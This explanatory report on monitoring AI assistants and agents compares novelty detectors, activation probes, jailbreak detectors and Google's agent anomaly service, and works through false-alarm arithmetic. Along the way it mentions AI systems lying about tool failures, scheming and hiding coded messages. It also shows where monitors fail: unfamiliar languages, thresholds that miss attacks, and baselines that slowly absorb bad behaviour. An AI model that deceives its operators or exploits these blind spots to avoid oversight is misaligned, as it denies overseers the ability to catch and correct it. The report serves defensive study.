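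However, the comparison slightly disadvantages the all-but-one model, which flags 1% of safe conversations. Each of the six models in the union may flag 1%, so together they could flag up to 6%. The all-but-one models also did much better on average than the original guard model with novelty scores. Some of that lead arises because the two tool-related failures resemble each other. Without those two, the all-but-one models average 58.3% and the guard model with novelty scores averages 54.3%, and scheming accounts for the whole difference. Training on other hazards therefore looks at least as useful as adding novelty scores. Feng and colleagues do not report whether novelty scores would still help a guard model with this broader training.

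Ordinary tests can hide how much worse a detector trained on known hazards performs on new data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, used 18 collections of prompts to train linear probes to detect malicious ones. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one collection at a time for testing, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

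Six of the collections contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so a probe could do well by recognizing where a prompt came from. Fomin found that a classifier could identify a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time. His test is still easier than MOOD, because a new collection may contain familiar kinds of attack.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The guard model alone flagged none of MOOD's 500 harmless Swahili conversations, so the Mahalanobis distance caused the 98.4% false-alarm rate when the two were combined.

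This also helps explain the failures on tools. The distance score responded far more to a change of language than to a change in honesty. The guard model confidently rated the Swahili conversations safe, and the distance score overrode it nearly every time, but the score rarely overrode the guard model when an assistant lied about a tool.

Feng and colleagues then added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's normal data. The false-alarm rate on the others fell to 7.6%, and average recall on the English hazards stayed at 44.8%. So few examples can matter because normal conversations vary very little in whatever direction separates Swahili from English. If Swahili conversations lie 200 standard deviations out in that direction, adding 20 of them to 50,000 normal ones raises the variance from 1 to about

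1 + (20 / 50,000) × 200² = 17

The standard deviation is then about 4.1, and the distance falls from 200 to about 49.

This is encouraging for novelty detection, because the operator needs only a few checked examples of the new harmless traffic and none of the hazard. But adding these examples makes the detector less sensitive to anything that differs from normal data in the same direction. MOOD has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so the test can't show whether the detector would now miss them. MOOD also has no harmless coded messages or honest reports of failed tools, which an operator might need to add in the same way.

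Other combinations raised fewer alarms. Adding only perplexity to the guard model gave a false-alarm rate of 10.9% on Swahili and a published average recall of 43.1%. Feng and colleagues also had a language model score its certainty that each conversation was aligned. Adding that score to the guard model's gave 41.2% recall and flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. This improved recall less than the Mahalanobis distance did, but added almost no alarms.

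### Novelty detectors without a guard model

MOOD's main results don't include perplexity or the Mahalanobis distance on its own. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) tested such detectors alone on six language models. The researchers fitted the detectors to about 206,000 safe examples per model and tested them on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks. The detectors used the activations at the end of the model's own reply, so they reflected the protected model's behavior more directly than MOOD's monitors did.

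One new detector uses a sparse autoencoder trained on safe examples and sorts those examples into clusters. It keeps only the latents that are active most often in the safe data, which limits the number of irrelevant features without using any examples of hazards. To score an input, it adds up how far each of these latents is from its average in the nearest cluster.

On each of the five larger models, the best novelty detector had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.942. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, five times the rate in MOOD, the detector with the highest recall on each model caught between 46% and 73% of hazards. The new detectors had average AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.909, only slightly better than the 0.903 of a simple mixture of bell-shaped distributions. Linear probes trained on labelled unsafe examples caught between 91% and 96% of hazards, but they had the advantage of being trained on the kinds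 of hazard in the test.

Chen and colleagues found a problem similar to the one with Swahili even when the new harmless text was in English. When they added everyday sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help that the detector had not seen, its AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, meaning the detector tended to rate harmful cases as less suspicious than harmless ones.

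To correct this, they rescaled the scores within each cluster using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, which raised the AUROC of their two detectors to at least 0.96. The correction works because harmful and unfamiliar harmless cases tend to fall into different clusters. But it also turns a novelty detector into a known-hazard detector, and the test doesn't show how well it would detect another kind of hazard.

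In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) tested 25 detectors on teams of AI agents solving escape-room puzzles and found a similar advantage for labelled examples. The anomalies were mistakes in the task, such as wrong calculations or tool calls. The agents ran on newer models than MOOD's, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. The best detector fitted only to normal steps had an AUROC of 0.70. With labels for 5% of the anomalies, the best score was 0.80, and with full labels it was 0.88. The labelled and test mistakes were of the same kinds, so this comparison doesn't measure performance on held-out failures either.

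Mistakes in planning the order of the puzzles were the hardest to find, with an average AUROC of 0.51 across detectors. Detectors without labels often did worse on mistakes that ruined a puzzle than on those that didn't. Ma and colleagues think each step of such a mistake can look plausible on its own, and suggest checking whether the agents' steps are consistent with one another.

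## What false alarms cost in deployment

Feng and colleagues set their monitors to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, and their best combination then caught a published average of a little over 45% of hazards. Suppose an operator with 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them hazardous, installs a monitor with those two rates. The monitor flags about 45 of the hazardous conversations and about 100,000 of the harmless ones (1% of 9,999,900), so only about one alert in 2,200 is real.

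The share of alerts that are real is the precision. If π is the share of traffic that is hazardous, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When hazards are this rare, lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than raising recall. Doubling recall to 90% would make one alert in 1,100 real, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make one in 220 real.

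Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert and so can review about 100 a day. The table uses a recall of 45% throughout, which is optimistic because a detector with a stricter threshold also misses more hazards.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Alerts that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.045% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.45% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 4.3% | 11 |
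| 0.001% | 100 | 31% | 2 |
| 0.00045% | 45 | 50% | 1 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, each of the thousand reviewers would see a real hazard about once every 22 working days. A team of about ten could keep up if the rate were 0.01%, a hundred times lower than the rate used in MOOD. For half the alerts to be real, the rate would have to be about one in 220,000, and a builder would need at least that many held-out normal cases to guarantee that rate.

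An operator who refuses flagged requests automatically doesn't need reviewers. Anthropic's final system refused 0.05% of traffic. At that rate, an operator handling 10 million conversations a day would refuse 5,000 of them. That may be acceptable when a mistaken refusal leaves someone without one answer, but less so when it stops an agent halfway through a payroll run.

### Lessons from intrusion detection

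Computer security had the same argument decades earlier. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning proposed finding break-ins by keeping a statistical profile of how each person used a computer and flagging departures from it. She assumed that anyone exploiting a weakness would have to use the system abnormally. She also chose measurements with particular intrusions in mind. Someone guessing passwords would cause many failed logins, and someone using a stolen account might log in at an odd hour. The rival method, signature detection, looks for patterns that specialists have already linked to attacks.

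In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated how well either method would have to perform in a small office network. He assumed 100,000 logged events a day, two of them intrusions, and one security officer with other duties. If a detector caught 70% of intrusions and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless events, 58% of its alarms would be real. At one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day. One person could read them all, but at most 2% of the alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the officer to stop caring about them.

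Besides adding to the number of alerts, false alarms can make people distrust the detector. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of people running power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would distrust an alarm that was wrong half the time. Attackers can take advantage of this distrust. Axelsson cites old advice to burglars to test an alarm while the building is in normal use, when the guards are used to false alarms.

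When Axelsson compared published results with his requirement, every anomaly detector had at least ten times too many false alarms. The best signature detector in a test for DARPA, the American defence research agency, nearly met the requirement. This was thin evidence against anomaly detection, since he had found only one suitable study of it. Two other systems, which learned the normal sequences of requests that particular programs make to the operating system, also came close. Axelsson did not class them as anomaly detectors, but their results suggest that learning what is normal works better when the monitored activity is narrow. As expected, the signature detectors' recall fell sharply on attacks they had not met before.

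In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organizations used machine-learning anomaly detectors on their networks despite extensive research. They thought machine learning was better at recognizing things similar to its training examples than at finding meaningful outliers. They also pointed to the serious consequences of errors, the great variety of normal traffic, the difficulty of turning an anomaly report into something an operator can act on, and the lack of good test data.

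The problem of varied traffic carries over fully to AI systems and is probably worse there, because people can ask a general assistant for anything in any language. In the Swahili test, a change of language alone set off nearly every alarm. Testing is also still hard, because the most realistic data are private conversations. The consequences of errors have changed more, because a language model can read 100,000 flagged conversations a day, which no team of people could do. It can also generate a plain-language explanation of what looked wrong, which, if correct, makes an alert easier to act on. Builders can now generate artificial examples of any hazard they can describe.

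### Jailbreak detectors at a strict threshold

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) examines how well jailbreak detectors work when only low false-alarm rates count. It tested four detectors that use a chat model's activations or gradients (how its error would change if its weights changed) and a fifth that uses perplexity. The tests covered twelve kinds of jailbreak and four older chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

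One of the detectors, MTK, combines examples of known hazards with novelty detection. It compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts, and counts how many harmful ones lie closer than the nearest harmless ones at each layer. It then flags prompts whose pattern of counts across the layers is unusual for a harmless prompt.

Each threshold was first set to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. MTK then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts that real users had typed into a chatbot, depending on the model. In a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs flagged more than 5%. The thresholds were imprecise because they were based on only 200 Dolly prompts, but most of the excess was too large to be due to chance.

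Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5% but lowered recall. On Llama 2, MTK caught 96.5% of jailbreaks with the Dolly threshold but also flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts. With the new threshold, it caught 57.0% of jailbreaks. The results were much worse at a false-alarm rate of 1%, as the averages for Llama 3 show.

| Detector on Llama 3 | AUROC | Recall at 5% false alarms | Recall at 1% false alarms |
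|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe (gradients) | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| HiddenDetect (activations) | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |

MTK had the highest AUROC, but at a 1% false alarm rate it caught fewer than half as many jailbreaks as the linear probe. The probe caught 41.6%, the best result at that rate for any detector using a model's internals, on any of the four models. Perplexity had an AUROC not far above chance but caught almost as many jailbreaks as MTK, because it caught every example of one attack, SAA, which puts a request into a fixed template and adds a string of odd text. It caught few of the jailbreaks written in fluent language.

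On SAA, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on Llama 3 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at the threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts. This can happen because AUROC averages over all thresholds. If every attack scored higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%, the AUROC would be 0.92, but the 5% threshold would catch no attacks. On Llama 2, recall on SAA jumped from 11.4% to 100% when the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, so an operator could easily set the threshold slightly too high and miss most of the attacks.

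These tests were easier than they could have been, since the attackers did not try to evade the detectors. But they may also judge the detectors too harshly, because a missed prompt need not lead to harm. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that an automated judge had called harmful and found that only three contained help somebody could act on. The probe was also trained on just 1,600 prompts. Cunningham and colleagues had far more material on a narrower set of hazards, and their probe caught nearly all attacks at a much stricter threshold. Activation-based detectors can therefore achieve a low false-alarm rate, at least when their builders know the hazard well.

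A false alarm rate of 1% is still a hundred times the one in 10,000 that the team of ten reviewers in the opening example could handle. The researchers measured false alarms on 500 harmless prompts per collection, which is too few to estimate a rate that low.

### Google's detector for agents

One way to reduce the number of alerts is to have a language model check them before a person does. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection works like this for AI agents that businesses run on its cloud platform. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

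1. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models scan the logs and pick out unusual sessions.
2. A further analysis judges each flagged session and explains its verdict in plain language.
3. The deepest layer examines individual tool calls and their parameters.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (September 2026) reports that the second layer uses a language model and that the service was in private preview. In its example, a user asks an agent to list a company's inventory 100 items at a time until the agent has retrieved the whole catalogue. No request causes an error or breaks an explicit rule. The first layer detects the number and repetition of calls, and the second classifies this as systematic copying of the catalogue. The second layer then reports "resource exhaustion" of critical severity, with a probability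 of 95%.

The detector needs no earlier example of this user's trick, but each stage relies on some knowledge of hazards. The first layer could find the session only because somebody had decided to measure call volume and repetition. An assistant that lies once about a playlist makes an ordinary number of calls, so the first layer might never pass that session to the language model. The language model can recognize catalogue copying because of its training. Google also supplies default detectors for a list of risks to agents from OWASP, a software-security organization. The risks include tool misuse, privilege abuse, failures that spread from one agent to another, and agents that abandon their assigned role.

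A separate service looks for attacks that specialists already know. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists detectors for programs that threat intelligence has identified as malicious, for searches for passwords, for a protocol used to mine cryptocurrency, and for several catalogued software flaws. But the list also includes a small novelty detector for a feature that experts consider important, which raises an alarm when a program that does not normally open a command shell does so. According to Axelsson, researchers proposed in 1988 to combine novelty detection with detection of known attacks.

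Google's documentation for Agent Anomaly Detection gives no recall or false-alarm rate. Google Cloud assigns each finding a confidence score between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.95 is informative only if about 95% of findings with that score are real. Suppose the first layer performs like the monitor in the opening example and passes on 45 real hazards and 100,000 false alarms. A judge that classifies 95% of each group correctly would confirm 43 of the hazards and 5,000 of the false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its findings would be real. For half of its findings to be real, it could confirm only about one in 2,300 of the false alarms. It also couldn't catch the 55 hazards the first layer missed.

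A language model may well be that accurate on clear cases, but the harmless sessions it receives are the ones that already looked strange. For example, an auditor with good reason to download the whole inventory would produce much the same log as a thief.

### What is normal for an agent

Whether the download is suspicious depends on who asked for it and why. Many security teams don't yet have a usable baseline of what their agents normally do. Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, surveyed 525 security professionals at organizations with more than 1,000 employees. According to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (November 2026), nearly half said their organizations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five said they were very or extremely effective. The obstacles respondents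 most often named to using baselines more widely were false alarms and the difficulty of defining normal activity.

The vendor benefits from the finding that companies need help, and the respondents were judging their own employers. Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. IT Brew reports that 87% of teams said they had mostly or fully put behavioural baselines into operation, while Help Net Security reports that roughly half had baselines for AI agents. The survey is better evidence that security teams find the problem hard than of how well any detector works.

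The survey also suggests that five minutes per alert is optimistic. Just over half of the respondents said their organizations typically took at least four hours to investigate and resolve an anomaly. Many false alarms would take much less time to dismiss, but a reviewer who spent four hours on each alert could handle only two a day.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to collect two to four weeks of baseline measurements for each agent before switching on anomaly detection. These include how often the agent uses each tool and how often it hands a task to a person. That works for an agent whose work is steady, but an accounting agent observed for two weeks mid-month would look abnormal when it first closed the books. The baseline can adapt automatically as work changes, but then it can also absorb a slow change for the worse. Axelsson noted the same danger in anomaly detectors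 that learn continuously, because an attacker can gradually train them to treat an intrusion as normal.

A better baseline would account for the task. Suppose 1% of an agent's sessions are requests to send a newsletter, and the agent sends bulk email in 90% of those and in one of every 10,000 other sessions. Bulk email then occurs in about 0.9% of all sessions, and nearly all of it is legitimate. A detector that ignores the task would have to flag all of it or none, while one that estimates p(action | task) can pass the newsletters and flag bulk email from a session that was supposed to summarize a report.

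The improvement requires someone to realize that the task matters and to record it, which takes knowledge of the feature but not of any particular hazard. It also splits the normal data into smaller sets, and a task the agent has never had before has no baseline. A builder could use a language model to judge whether an action suits the task, but would then be relying on the model's judgment instead of on observed behaviour.

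### From novelty to known hazard

An operator can reduce repeated false alarms by learning from each alert. The cycle has four steps:

1. A novelty detector flags an unfamiliar case.
2. A reviewer decides whether it is harmful.
3. Harmless cases join the trusted set, and harmful ones become training examples or rules for a known-hazard detector.
4. The builder refits the detectors, resets the thresholds, and tests them again on recent traffic and on hazards they used to catch.

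AdaptiveGuard automates part of this, and Google plans something similar for rules that customers write. A Google engineer told Help Net Security that customers would be able to describe an anomaly in ordinary language and test the resulting detector on past traffic.

The final test matters because learning one hazard can weaken detection of others, as happened with the pictures of clothing. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with examples built like the SAA attack. For comparison, they separately replaced 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. The table gives recall at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

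| Model | SAA: ordinary replacements | SAA: SAA-like replacements | Other eleven attacks: ordinary replacements | Other eleven attacks: SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama 2, the new examples did what an operator would hope. On Llama 3 and Vicuna, they made detection of the new attack, SAA, perfect but lowered scores on the other attacks by about six or seven points. On Mistral, they failed even on SAA and ruined detection of everything else. An operator who retested only the new attack would not have noticed the losses on Llama 3 and Vicuna. Reviewers also make mistakes, and a hazard that a reviewer mistakenly approves becomes part of the normal data.

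The cycle can begin only after somebody reviews an example of the hazard. If the detector flags a share r of the hazard's occurrences and reviewers read a random share v of the alerts, the hazard will occur 1/(r × v) times on average before a reviewer sees it. With 45% recall and a team that reads 1,000 of the 100,000 daily alerts, that is about 220 occurrences. If the hazard occurs 100 times a day, the team would find it in just over two days on average. If the team instead read 1,000 random conversations a day from all 10 million, finding it would take about 100 days. A detector with very low precision can therefore still be very useful for discovering that a problem exists.

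This advantage disappears when a hazard looks ordinary. Feng and colleagues' monitor with both novelty scores caught 0.7% of the lies about tools. With the same team, about 14,000 such lies would occur before a reviewer saw one among the alerts, compared with 10,000 if the team read random conversations. Operators therefore have reason to spend some of their reviewers' time on conversations that no detector flagged.

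A few hundred false claims about playlists may be tolerable before anyone discovers the problem. But if a hazard does catastrophic damage the first time, that first occurrence has to be caught, and the chance of that is r × v, or 0.45% in the example. The chance would be 45% if reviewers read every alert, but the alert would still have to arrive before the damage. Google's detector analyses sessions outside the live path to avoid slowing agents down. Applications can use its findings to block later tool calls, but the call that revealed the problem may already have gone through.

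The alternative is to hold an action until a person or a detector has checked it. Doing this for all 10 million conversations would bring back the false-alarm problem, but few actions are irreversible. If only 1,000 conversations a day involved deleting a live database or transferring a large sum, ten people could review all of them without an anomaly detector. A novelty detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would stop about ten harmless ones a day. The operator would need to know which actions could do lasting damage, but not why an agent might take them or what the session would look like beforehand. This wouldn't prevent damage from an action that nobody thought to list, such as an ordinary-looking reply that gives somebody the missing step in making a weapon.
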